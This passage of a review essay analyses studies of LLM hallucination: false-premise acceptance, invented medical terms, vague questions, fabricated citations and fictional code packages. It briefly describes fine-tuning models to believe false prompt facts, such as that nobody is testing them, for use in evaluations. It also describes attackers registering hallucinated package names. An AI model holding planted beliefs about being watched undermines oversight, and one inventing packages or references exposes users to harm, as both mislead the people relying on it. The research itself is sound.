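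Madiraju measured how often the models flagged the question as unanswerable and how often they gave an answer anyway. Some replies did both. These are the results for 150 problems in which the premise concerned someone already in the problem:

| Model | Flagged, inert premise | Flagged, usable premise | Answered, inert premise | Answered, usable premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 85% | 55% | 37% | 55% |
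| Qwen2.5-3B | 67% | 47% | 47% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 74% | 19% | 40% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 91% | 79% | 23% | 49% |

The direction was the same when the premise was about someone who did not appear in the problem. The difference in flagging was smaller in the larger model of each family, but it did not disappear.

Another comparison used prompts that either asked for a fact missing from the problem or asserted a value for it. On arithmetic problems, Gemma-4-E2B flagged 87% of the questions that asked for the missing fact but only 49% of those that asserted it, and its unsupported answers rose from 3% to 27%. Both Qwen models shifted in the same direction. On questions about a passage, Gemma's flagging fell by a similar amount, but the Qwen models flagged at least 94% of questions whether or not the prompt asserted the fact. Madiraju calls the Qwen results uninformative because the rates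 are near the ceiling. That seems too generous to the hypothesis that asserting a missing fact reduces flagging, because a rate of 98% could easily have fallen, and in Qwen2.5-3B it rose to 100%.

Madiraju concludes that models check whether they have enough material to continue (sufficiency) more reliably than whether the source supports that material (validity). They may do less checking than this suggests. Only a usable premise, not an inert one, makes the question answerable, so a model that calculates whenever it can and otherwise objects would produce the same results.

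It's also debatable whether the models made a mistake. The premises were unsupported, but nothing showed them to be false, and the prompts did not tell the models to use only the information in the problem. A user can assume a price of $3, which makes $42 the right total. As Madiraju acknowledges, the experiment does not show that models miss unsupported premises when asked to check for them. Accepting an unsupported number matters more when it comes from a search tool or another program, since the model may then pass it on to a user who never assumed it.

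On passage questions, models sometimes claimed that the passage contained the user's premise, for example that it gave the number of charters the Normans recorded each year. This is fabrication, because the model invented a source for the number. Madiraju does not report how often this happened.

A test that used values that were actually wrong gives the hypothesis better support. Madiraju took worked solutions and either deleted an intermediate number or replaced it with a wrong one that the model could have checked against the problem. Gemma-4-E2B reached the correct answer 98% of the time when a number late in the solution was missing, but only 35% of the time when it was wrong, and the model flagged only about a third of the wrong values. The test covered only one small model, and the pattern did not hold when a model judged other solutions. Gemma-4-26B, asked whether a worked solution's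 answer followed, objected to 29% of solutions with an invented fact and only 5% of those with a deleted step, the reverse of what Madiraju had predicted.

### Whether the model believes the premise

Going along with a false premise is different from taking it as true. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, wanted models that would believe whatever the prompt told them, because researchers who test an AI system's behavior sometimes need it to hold a false belief, such as that nobody is testing it. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write a bank of 10,280 false facts in 31 fields, divided into four categories:

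- Egregious facts contradict basic knowledge, for example that light travels more slowly than sound.
- Subtle facts are plausible enough that only an expert would object, such as that Newton first gave his second law as F = ma in the *Principia*.
- Facts from before the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends, change a detail of a real event. One gives the wrong mass for the Higgs boson at its discovery in 2012.
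- Facts from after the cutoff describe events that the model can't know about, such as CERN discovering a new force in March 2026.

Sutradhar and Roger found that putting a false fact in the prompt rarely led the unmodified Qwen3-8B to show belief in it. They counted a reply as showing belief only if it acted on the fact without naming the prompt as the source. The model did this 9% of the time on simple questions and almost never on harder tasks, such as estimates that depended on the fact indirectly. When it did act on the fact in the harder tasks, it almost always said where the fact came from.

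The models' acceptance came from fine-tuning, or further training on a chosen set of texts. Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen on news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated a false fact as true, each preceded by that fact in a marked field of the prompt. The model learned to treat whatever appeared in the field as its own knowledge. After training on 100 facts, it showed belief in 65% of replies about unseen facts. This rose to 86% after training on 10,000 facts. Facts from after the cutoff remained harder to instill because the model more often attributed them to the prompt.

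The models' hidden states fit this account. Sutradhar and Roger used a tool that translates hidden states into the words most strongly associated with them. When the unmodified model processed answers that relied on a false fact in its prompt, words such as "false" and "wrong" came up more often than when the prompt contained no fact, but this didn't happen in the fine-tuned model. So an ordinary model may go along with a false premise while representing it as false. The evidence comes from small models, though, and from facts in a specialized field rather than users' questions.

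The fine-tuned models' replies also show the difference between accepting a premise and adding to it. Given the false premise that Apple was founded in 1995, Qwen calculated that the company was 28 years old in 2023, which follows from the premise. Given a prompt about a made-up "Steinmann thermal compression effect" in the Earth's crust, a fine-tuned OLMo model added that a Hermann Steinmann had proposed it in 1909 and that an experiment had confirmed it between 1996 and 2006, none of which was in the prompt. But the training documents were full of invented supporting detail, so fine-tuning may have taught the model to elaborate in this way.

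### Invented details in patient cases

A 2025 study by Mahmud Omar and colleagues looked for such elaboration in ordinary chatbots. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, the researchers wrote fictional patient cases, each with one made-up disease, symptom or test, and gave them to leading models. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* reports that there were 300 cases and that the made-up terms included "serum neurostatin" and "cardiac spiral sign". One chatbot described Helkand disease, which does not exist, as a rare genetic disorder that causes malabsorption and diarrhea.

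Madiraju's $3 was all the model needed to produce an answer, but the name of a nonexistent disease gives it almost nothing to work with. The model has to invent the inheritance and symptoms of Helkand disease, so describing them is fabrication as well as acceptance of a false statement. In this respect, the test resembles a question about an unknown person, except that the unknown name appears in an otherwise normal medical case.

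The six models repeated or elaborated on the planted detail in 50–82% of cases. Omar and colleagues then reran the cases with one added line warning that some of the information might be inaccurate. The average rate fell from 66% to 44%, according to EMARKETER's *Most GenAI chatbots are vulnerable to hallucinations*. One of the researchers described this as cutting errors "nearly in half", but the reduction in those averages is a third. Because the cases stayed the same, the comparison is good evidence that the warning caused the drop.

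In a later study by the same group, *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the planted detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. A single cautionary prompt reduced GPT-5's rate to under 8%, so the model could evidently avoid most of these errors when warned.

"Adopted or elaborated" combines the two kinds of failure, so the rates don't show how often the models invented something new. A model that copies "serum neurostatin" into a list of test results invents less than one that explains what a high level means. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) uses a stricter design for dentistry, with 45 questions that name nonexistent things. It counts any substantive elaboration as unsupported, which comes closer to measuring fabrication.

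Planted terms also make the test artificial. A review of medical robustness studies, *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, lists the 2025 study among those that do not mimic real practice, because it relies on intentional misrepresentation. The misspelled drugs and misremembered diagnoses in real notes usually resemble something that exists, so a model might recover the intended term. The 50–82% range is therefore a poor guide to how often chatbots elaborate on false details in clinics.

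### The cost of doubting every premise

A prompt that makes a model doubt invented diseases could also make it doubt real ones. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) measured this kind of over-correction in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*. They compared simply asking a question with methods for catching false presuppositions, such as instructing the model to look for them or extracting each presupposition and checking it separately. A judge model scored the replies from 1 to 5, giving a 5 to replies that clearly identified and explained a false presupposition, and to replies that didn't try to correct anything in an ordinary question.

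In almost every setting, the methods that did better on false presuppositions did worse on true ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common false presuppositions are. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 real user questions and found one in about 13% of them. With $V_F$ as the average score on questions with false presuppositions and $V_T$ as the average score on the rest, the expected score is

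$$V = 0.13\,V_F + 0.87\,V_T$$

For each point a method loses on ordinary questions, it has to gain about 6.7 points on the others ($0.87/0.13$) to keep the same overall score. The largest possible gain on this scale is 4 points, so a method that loses more than about 0.6 points on ordinary questions can't make up the loss. By this measure, simply asking the question gave the best results.

The 13% is uncertain because it comes from a sample of 100, which is consistent with a true share of about 8% to 21%. In earlier datasets of natural questions, the share was 21–25%. At 25%, a gain of only 3 points on questions with false presuppositions would offset each point lost on the other questions. Wang and colleagues expect false presuppositions to be more common in fields such as medicine and law, where many users lack background knowledge. The score also counts a missed falsehood and an unnecessary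 correction as equally harmful, which would be hard to defend for a question about cancer treatment.

Weak fact-checking caused most of the trouble. When Google's Gemini 3 Flash checked individual presuppositions from questions about cancer without any documents, it correctly rejected 93% of the false ones but accepted only 33% of the true ones. With reasoning switched on, those figures were 98% and 22%. Qwen2.5-7B, given every available document, rejected all the false presuppositions and accepted 7% of the true ones, which is about as good as rejecting everything. These checkers seem to treat whatever they can't verify as false, so they would score well on a benchmark made up only of false presuppositions.

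Better evidence helped on simpler facts. With web search, Gemini rejected 94% of false presuppositions about facts from the Wikidata database and accepted 76% of true ones. Even at those rates, if 13 of 100 presuppositions were false, Gemini would catch about 12 of them but wrongly reject about 21 true ones. Each wrong rejection could give the user a false correction instead of a true answer.

Asking a model to sort questions before answering can also make it worse at both answering valid questions and rejecting flawed ones. Madiraju instructed Gemma-4-E2B to label each question as one to answer, one that needed more information or one to reject. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61% to 39%, and correct rejection of questions with contradictory information fell from 30% to 5%. This was a single prompt on one small model, and it did far worse than the one-line warnings in the medical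 studies. Those warnings told the model that the information might be wrong, whereas Madiraju's prompt required it to choose a label before working on the problem.

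## Vague and complicated questions

Some questions contain nothing false but leave out something the answer depends on. Researchers call these questions underspecified. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. A model can ask which version the user means, list all three actresses, or pick one without mentioning the choice. Other questions are complete but hard to follow because they nest one clause inside another or contain many details.

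An early study of wording, Rawte, Priya and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relationship between LLM Hallucinations and Prompt Linguistic Nuances*, gave 2,500 New York Times tweets as prompts to 15 models, including GPT-2 and GPT-4. Crowd workers marked sentences in the output with invented people, places or numbers, or misread acronyms. The researchers then scored the prompts for three properties:

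- Readability came from the Flesch formula, which favors short sentences and short words.
- Formality rose with the share of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, and fell with the share of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections.
- Concreteness was the average of ratings for single words, from abstract ones such as "justice" to tangible ones such as "apple".

Models hallucinated less on more formal and more concrete prompts, while the results for readability were mixed. Rawte and colleagues call the study preliminary, and their measures of style also reflect how much information a prompt contains. Replacing "he" with a name raises a prompt's formality score, but it also tells the model who the question is about. In their example, they change "Who owned the ships in the Boston Tea Party?" to "Which American merchant owned the ship Dartmouth in the Boston Tea Party?" The new version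 tells the model that the owner was American, which it had got wrong.

### The 369,837-question study

Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, looked for risky features on a much larger scale. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o tag 369,837 questions from 13 question-answering datasets for the presence or absence of 17 features, such as negation, rare words and lack of specificity. They also used parsing software to measure properties such as the number of clauses.

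GPT-4o may have memorized well-known benchmark questions, so the researchers tested six paraphrases of each question instead of the original. They called a question safe if GPT-4o answered all six correctly, borderline if it got one to three wrong, and risky if it got four or more wrong. Each answer's score gave a weight of 0.6 to a language model's verdict and a combined weight of 0.4 to two measures of word overlap with the answer key. The cutoff was 0.5, so the result always matched the verdict.

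The share of risky questions varied widely by format. It was 8% for questions that came with a passage containing the answer, 23% for multiple-choice questions, and 45% for open questions without a passage.

To estimate the contribution of each feature, Watson and colleagues used ordinal regression, a method for outcomes that have an order but no measured distance between them. The model adds up a risk score $\eta$ for each question, and two cut points $\tau_k$ divide the scale into safe, borderline and risky:

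$$\frac{\Pr(Y > k)}{\Pr(Y \le k)} = e^{\eta - \tau_k}, \qquad \eta = \sum_j \beta_j x_j$$

For a tagged feature, $x_j$ is 1 if the question has it and 0 if not. The left side is the odds of landing above a cut point, meaning the chance of landing above it divided by the chance of not doing so. A feature with coefficient $\beta_j$ multiplies those odds by $e^{\beta_j}$, its odds ratio. For lack of specificity, $\beta$ is 0.868 and the odds ratio is 2.38. If a specific question has a 20% chance of being risky, its odds are 20/80, or 0.25. An otherwise identical vague question has odds of about 0.60, or a 37% chance. The risk less than doubles, even though the odds ratio is above two.

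| Feature | Example or meaning | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of specificity | "Tell me about Tesla." | 2.38 |
| Clause complexity | Several subordinate clauses | 1.76 |
| Negation | "Which is not an inherited trait in humans?" | 1.36 |
| Excessive details | Details that the answer doesn't depend on | 1.28 |
| Unclear reference | "Is he the same person who founded the company?" | 1.24 |
| Ambiguous words | "Describe the function of a cell." | 1.10 |
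| Rare words | "Define syzygy in orbital mechanics." | 1.10 |
| Presupposition | "When did the CEO admit the fraud?" | 1.06 |
| Superlatives | "What is the fastest marine mammal?" | 0.90 |
| Clear intention | "Summarize the article in three bullets." | 0.85 |
| Number of clauses | Scaled count from a parser | 0.77 |
| Answerability | "Who wrote The Road?" | 0.33 |

Several features that confuse people have little effect on fabrication. Rare and ambiguous words raise the odds by only about 10%, and superlatives slightly lower them. Watson and colleagues also list complex negation among the features with little effect, but its odds ratio of 1.36 is the third highest, and elsewhere they call the association strong. Presupposition has an odds ratio of 1.06, which doesn't contradict the false-premise experiments because GPT-4o tagged 87% of the questions as containing a presupposition, whether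 or not it was true.

Of the three properties from 2023, concreteness most closely matches a feature in this list. That feature, lack of specificity, has the largest harmful effect. Rare words, which affect readability, have little effect. Formality is not among the 17 features.

Questions with a given feature may also differ from the rest in other ways. Watson and colleagues therefore estimated how likely each question was to have the feature, given its other features, dataset and format, and compared questions with similar likelihoods. They consider two effects well supported. Lack of specificity raised the chance of a risky label by 20–21 percentage points, and clause complexity raised it by 8–10. There were too few comparable questions to assess the effects of answerability, clear intention, negation and excessive details.

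Another problem with the answerability tag is that the same version of GPT-4o tagged the questions and answered them, so it may have tagged a question as answerable partly because it could answer it correctly. It tagged "Beyoncé would take a break from music in which year?" as unanswerable, although a biography could give the answer.

### What a vague question is missing

Even the two well-supported effects are only correlations, because nobody varied the questions experimentally. The matching can't account for anything the researchers did not record, such as how obscure the requested fact is, and vague questions might also be about more obscure facts.

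Scoring is also difficult because an underspecified question can have several right answers, while the answer key usually contains only one. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) takes its title from a real benchmark question. The key gives Manchester City, and GPT-4o answered Leicester City. That answer could be reasonable if "the championship" means the Championship, the second tier of English football. GPT-4o would then have answered a different question from the one its author meant, without inventing anything.

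Huang and colleagues used a language model to find underspecified questions in four benchmarks, and it flagged between 16% and 53% of the questions in each. The model was right only about 74% of the time on labelled questions, so the 16% could be largely false alarms. Another model then rewrote the flagged questions to fit the answer in the key. GPT-4o's score for word overlap with the key rose from 34.6% to 51.8% on HotpotQA and from 37.0% to 57.3% on Natural Questions. The rewriting model could see the correct answer, so it may have added clues as well as removing ambiguity, and Huang and colleagues treat the gains as an upper bound. Even so, a sizable part of what looks like hallucination on vague questions may come from the answer keys. HotpotQA is also one of the largest datasets in the study by Watson and colleagues.

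Some of the questions that GPT-4o tagged as vague or unclear, such as "Where did this pattern come from?" and "What type of forested areas can be found on the highest terrace?", seem to have been written about a particular passage. One of the datasets, SQuAD, consists of questions about Wikipedia passages, and the study used it both with and without the passages. Without its passage, a question about "this pattern" can't be answered. The tag may therefore partly identify questions that lost their context when the researchers reused them. People do leave out context when they write to a chatbot, but they may not do so in this way or this often.

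### Nested clauses

The results for complicated sentences seem to contradict each other. Clause complexity as tagged by GPT-4o raises the odds of a worse label, but the number of clauses counted by a parser lowers them. The two tools may have been applied to different text. The query length count included any passage that came with the question. If the clause count did too, a high number would often mean only that the model was given a passage, which was the safest format.

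The results for length make this plausible. Across all the questions, longer ones had a lower risk, with an odds ratio of 0.81, but among open questions without a passage, the risk rose with length. The odds ratios in the table don't adjust for dataset or format, so they can't separate the effect of a helpful passage from that of a long-winded question.

The 8–10 points for clause complexity do include that adjustment, but sentence structure may still not be the cause. A nested clause often adds a fact that the model has to find. Huang and colleagues quote a benchmark question about who developed the first effective vaccine against the disease that killed the father of a Hungarian composer born in 1811. The model has to identify Franz Liszt, then his father's cause of death, then the vaccine's developer. It would still need all three steps if the question were split into short sentences.

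Several of the same researchers later tested rewriting directly. In *No One Size Fits All*, Cho, Watson and colleagues (2026) selected questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly as originally worded but got wrong in one to three of five paraphrases. They then rewrote these questions in different ways. The table shows GPT-4o's average accuracy across 16 combinations of dataset and format.

| Rewriting applied to every question | Accuracy |
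|---|---|
| None | 68.1% |
| Remove nested clauses and complex syntax | 68.2% |
| Resolve vague references, using only the question itself | 66.1% |
| Define technical terms | 65.8% |
| Add relevant entities and attributes | 61.9% |

Simplifying the syntax made almost no difference. But most questions have no nested clauses to remove, so this result is limited evidence about whether complex syntax matters. In the larger study, GPT-4o tagged about 16% of the questions for clause complexity. If simplifying those questions raised accuracy on them by 10 points, overall accuracy would rise by less than 2 points, which variation among the datasets could easily hide.

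Watson and colleagues recommend adding constraints such as a time, place or name to a vague question. But when a model added the details by itself, accuracy dropped by 6 points (last row of the table), possibly because the rewriting model doesn't know what the user meant, so its additions can change the question's meaning.

Cho and colleagues also trained programs to choose a rewriting for each question based on its features, and the best reached 76.6%. They attribute the gain to matching the rewriting to the question. However, a program that ignored the features reached 75.6%, and programs of that type mostly settled on one rewriting per dataset. Using the best single rewriting for each dataset would average only about 69%, so something other than the choice of rewriting seems to have contributed to the programs' scores.

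### Removing a detail from the same question

A better test of vagueness is to ask the same question with and without a necessary detail. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues did this in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), using 142 factual questions and five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?", and the answer in the key stayed the same. The researchers registered their hypotheses before two of them scored the replies.

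| | Full question | Detail removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Asked for clarification or declined | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 39.1% | 52.0% |

With the detail removed, the five models asked for clarification or declined in about a third of cases, with little difference among them. They were wrong more often when they did answer, but the share of all questions that ended in a wrong answer fell slightly.

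The models skipped a third of the shortened questions, so the two columns don't cover exactly the same questions. Sadi and colleagues therefore also compared answers in the 469 cases where a model answered both versions. In 97 of them, the model was right with the detail and wrong without it, and in 20 the reverse was true. That is a net loss of 77 correct answers, or about 16 points, which is close to the 20–21 points in the larger study, although the two studies measure different outcomes.

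The same data also show why odds ratios from different studies are hard to compare. Pooling all the answers gives an odds ratio of 1.69 for removing the detail, while a model that accounts for each question's difficulty gives 4.12. The pooled figure is smaller because it averages over some questions that are so easy or so hard that removing a detail hardly changes the outcome. The 2.38 for lack of specificity comes from a third kind of calculation, so it can't be ranked against the other two.

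Accuracy is also a poor guide to fabrication here. If a model replies "Apache" to the question about "this chief", its answer is marked correct, but it had no basis in the question for choosing Geronimo's tribe over any other chief's. Some shortened questions still narrowed the answer down considerably, but others did not, so some correct answers must have been lucky guesses. A user could rarely recognize a guess from its wording. Only 27 of the 471 answers to shortened questions named the person or thing the model had assumed, or noted that something was missing. Wrong answers contained a hedge such as "I think" 27% of the time when the detail was missing and 22% when it was present, a difference that could be due to chance.

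The way abstentions are scored can greatly change the results. Both raters had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, and because they agreed closely, the usual reliability check didn't reveal the mistake. After a review, the researchers reclassified 238 replies to shortened questions as abstentions. If all of those had still counted as wrong, the share of wrong answers to shortened questions would have been about 68% instead of 34.5%, and removing detail would have seemed much more harmful.

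### How often models ask

Watson and colleagues had no category for abstentions either, so a reply asking which Tesla the user meant would have counted as a hallucination. This probably had little effect on their figures, because GPT-4o seldom asks. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave GPT-4o and nine other models 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. Typically over 95% of the replies contained an answer. The models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions, and less often when they were given relevant Wikipedia passages.

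The models did better when asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous. Most recognized 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. Su and Cardie conclude that models often recognize that a question is ambiguous but don't show it. But most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so part of this apparent ability is a tendency to say "ambiguous" when someone raises the possibility.

The models in *Wrong with Confidence* asked for clarification or declined to answer far more often, in about 34% of cases. This may be because they are newer, but the questions also differ. "This chief" clearly refers to something missing from the prompt, whereas "Who played Annie?" looks complete to anyone who knows of only one version. Models may be more likely to ask when a question's grammar shows that something is missing, though neither study tested this.

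A model that can search for sources may answer a vague question accurately but miss what the user wanted to know. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested three research agents (programs that search the web and write long reports with citations), one of which used GPT-5.4. The researchers removed the scope, the technical terms, the user's preferences, or all three from a question, then scored the reports against the needs expressed in the full question. Removing all three lowered the scores by 26–65%, depending on the agent and benchmark.

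The share of citations that supported the accompanying claims barely changed, from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4 and from 50.5% to 50.9% for a smaller agent, DR Tulu. One question asked about using nebulized tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after a tonsillectomy. When the question didn't mention the operation, DR Tulu's report shifted to bleeding in the lungs. Wen and colleagues conclude that vagueness makes reports miss the user's need without causing more hallucination. Their evidence covers only cited claims, so it could miss fabrications elsewhere in a report.

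The GPT-5.4 agent asked for clarification in 13–18% of cases when the researchers had removed everything they could from the question, but in less than 2% when only the scope was missing. The other two agents almost never asked. When agents noticed a gap, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. Those reports tended to lose more of their score than reports in which the agent noticed no gap, perhaps because agents usually notice only the more serious ones.

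## Requests for references, package names and other exact details

Models almost always reproduce the standard form of a scientific reference, with names, a year, a title, a journal and some numbers, even when the paper doesn't exist. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) had six models supply references for the same 63,944 places in scientific texts. Only 0.8–5.8% of the output was malformed, but depending on the model, 18% to just over 60% of the well-formed references matched nothing in a large database of publications. A closer check of 100 unmatched titles from each of two models found that 79 of GPT-5.1's and 97 of Claude 3.5 Haiku's were invented or garbled.

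Package names work in a similar way. A package is a bundle of ready-made code that programmers install by name, and the names often combine familiar words. For example, "express-fastrouter" sounds like an add-on for Express, a popular tool for building websites, but no such package existed when researchers asked models to use it. A model that has learned the pattern can produce many names that fit it, and readers can rarely tell which are false without looking them up.

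### One reference, field by field

This reference is an invented example:

> Miller, J., & Chen, L. (2021). Smartphone-based therapy for body dysmorphic disorder: A randomized trial. *Journal of Affective Disorders*, 284, 112–119.

Both surnames are common among researchers, so either is a reasonable guess, but the right combination is much harder to produce. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found that models without web search tended to get the first author right and invent the coauthors. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) describe a similar pattern they call "author bricolage", in which a model combines real surnames from a field into a team that never wrote the paper.

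The year is easier to guess. If the user wants research from the last ten years, a random guess will be right about one time in ten. The journal is also fairly predictable, because a limited number of journals publish trials on psychiatric disorders. In some journals, the volume number can be worked out from the year.

Page numbers are harder to guess than years. If a volume has 1,000 pages, the article could start on almost any of them, and the rest of the reference doesn't narrow this down. Ten equally likely years have an entropy of 3.3 bits, while 1,000 equally likely starting pages have about 10. A model can only get the pages right if it has memorized them or looks them up.

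Many references also include a DOI, a permanent identifier that works as a link. The first part identifies the publisher, but the rest can be almost anything. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) checked 33 DOIs that GPT-4o had attached to invented references, and 21 led to real but unrelated articles. A working link is therefore weak evidence that a reference is real.

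Accuracy by field can only be measured on real papers, because a nonexistent paper has no correct details. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three models with web search (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) the title and first author of 931 papers and asked for the full reference. The table shows how often each field was correct.

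| Field | Highly cited papers | Little-cited papers | Papers from 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surnames of all authors | 87.4% | 77.0% | 68.2% |
| Year | 98.7% | 88.3% | 67.0% |
| Journal or conference | 97.4% | 88.0% | 67.0% |
| Volume | 89.8% | 82.5% | 57.2% |
| Pages | 93.2% | 74.9% | 41.4% |
| DOI | 90.0% | 73.0% | 52.2% |

Accuracy drops most for page numbers between famous papers and new ones, as expected if models can't guess them. However, most of the errors were not fabrications. Across all fields, the models left out 10.1% of the details and made up 1.8%, though they made up 4.5% of page numbers.

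Errors also tended to occur together. The models got 83.6% of fields right, and each reference had about 8.3 fields to score. If errors were independent, the share of fully correct references would be

$$0.836^{8.3} \approx 0.23$$

but it was actually 50.9%. Some papers were simply harder than others, and a model sometimes described the wrong paper, which made several fields wrong at once.

### Well-studied and obscure topics

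A model has more opportunity to fabricate references when it is asked to choose them itself. For *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023), Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short papers on 42 topics and checked all 636 references. Linardon and colleagues report that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's in that study were fabricated.

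Linardon and colleagues then tested whether the topic matters. In June 2025, they asked GPT-4o for six literature reviews, two on each of three mental disorders that differ in how much research exists on them. One review of each disorder was a general overview, and the other was about digital treatments, such as apps. The table shows how many references were fabricated.

| Disorder | General review | Specialized review |
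|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder (most studied) | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder (least studied) | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |
| All three | 17 of 102 (17%) | 18 of 74 (24%) |

Across both kinds of review, the rate was 6% for depression, 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder. The overall difference between general and specialized reviews could easily be due to chance. The specialized review had a much higher rate than the general one for binge eating disorder, but a lower rate for body dysmorphic disorder.

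Each combination had only one review, and references in the same review aren't independent. The statistical tests treated them as independent, so even the difference between disorders is less certain than it looks. Still, that difference is consistent with the evidence that models make more mistakes about less familiar people and things.

Each prompt also asked for at least 20 references. According to Linardon and colleagues, about a dozen trials had tested digital treatments for binge eating disorder, and fewer had tested them for body dysmorphic disorder. GPT-4o gave 24 references for binge eating disorder and only 17 for body dysmorphic disorder, and it invented a smaller share of the 17. Asking for more references than a model can easily find might lead it to make some up, but two reviews aren't enough to establish this.

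Fabrication rates also depend heavily on the model. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, they ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%. Only two of the models ever declined to give references. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate across all responses, but it answered only about half the time.

### Invented references in published papers

Many invented references end up in published work. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host preprints (papers posted before peer review), and from PubMed Central, which hosts published journal articles.

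The researchers searched for each reference's title in scholarly databases and then in Google Scholar. Some real titles always go unmatched because of typing errors or gaps in the databases. They therefore used the unmatched rate from before language models were widespread as a baseline and counted only the excess:

$$\text{invented references} \approx (\text{unmatched rate} - \text{baseline rate}) \times \text{number of references}$$

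In August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. If the trend continued through December, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Nearly two-thirds of the August total came from PubMed Central, where the researchers checked a 10% sample of recent papers.

This is good evidence that the problem is large, but it reveals little about what causes models to invent references, because nobody knows which models the authors used, what they asked for, or whether search was on. Papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing had more invented references, and the two measures also had a correlation of 0.44 across arXiv's subfields. That is consistent with language models causing much of the increase, but authors who rely on AI may also check their references less carefully.

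The rates are far lower than in laboratory tests because authors find many references themselves and remove some of the false ones. The audit also missed real papers cited for claims they don't support, because it looked only for titles that don't exist.

### Packages and other requests in code

In programming, an invented detail can also be a security risk. If a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, an attacker can publish harmful code under that name and wait for people to install it. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, tested how 17 open models respond to requests that can't be met. They wrote 270 requests of 24 kinds, in six programming languages:

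- Eight kinds asked for something theoretically impossible, such as an algorithm that breaks a proven limit.
- Twelve kinds named something plausible that doesn't exist, such as a package or a language feature.
- The other four included misspelled package names and familiar problems with a twist.

Claude Opus 4.6 judged the responses and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 138. Overall, the models wrote code with no real basis for 54% of the requests and refused or pointed out the problem for 31%. For the rest, they gave a sound answer, for example by correcting a misspelled name. When similar requests could be met, the models wrongly refused in only one of 1,547 responses.

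| Kind of request | Code with no real basis |
|---|---|
| Fictional JavaScript package (npm) | 94% |
| Fictional Rust package | 87% |
| Fictional link between two systems | 86% |
| Fictional C header file | 76% |
| Fictional Go or Python package | 63% |
| Impossible speed or memory claims, machine learning limits and security myths | 42% |
| Fictional Java feature | 33% |
| Misspelled name of a real package | 14% |
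| Familiar problem with a twist | 5% |

The failure rate for fictional JavaScript packages was nearly seven times the rate for misspelled names. Dasu and colleagues conclude that models object to requests that look suspicious and go along with ones that look ordinary. But a misspelled name closely resembles a real package's name, so a model could also succeed by writing the more familiar name without noticing the mistake. A fictional package has no such counterpart, so the model can succeed only by refusing or suggesting a replacement.

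In these requests, as in the experiments on false premises, the user supplies the false name, but the model often adds many invented details. When a user asked how to load settings with "dotenv-vault-lite", a package that doesn't exist, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. The same request misled 16 of the 17 models. In another response, gpt-oss-120b invented a quotation from an Intel manual.

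Larger models were better at recognizing theoretical impossibilities, with the failure rate falling from 84% for models with up to 7 billion parameters to 32% for those with at least 80 billion. For fictional JavaScript and Rust packages, it fell only from 100% to 85%, probably because textbooks explain why certain algorithms are impossible, but almost nobody writes that a particular package doesn't exist. Larger models didn't always do better, since MiniMax-M3 failed on 50% of these package requests and the larger DeepSeek-V3.2 failed on all of them.

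The failure rate also varied with how the user presented the request. It was 64% for requests for an example for internal documentation and 63% for those about modernizing a service. It was 52% for users who mentioned a deadline, 44% for those with a "quick question" and 43% for those who said they were learning the language. Documentation requests failed more often than the last two groups by 21 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 8 to 34.

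Dasu and colleagues' experiment didn't test the effect of rephrasing the same task, though they sometimes describe the result that way. Each of the 270 requests appeared in only one of ten frames, so the documentation frame could have had harder requests. The ranking stayed the same when they adjusted for the average difficulty of each kind of request, but requests of the same kind can also differ in difficulty. Running every request through all ten frames would be a much better test.

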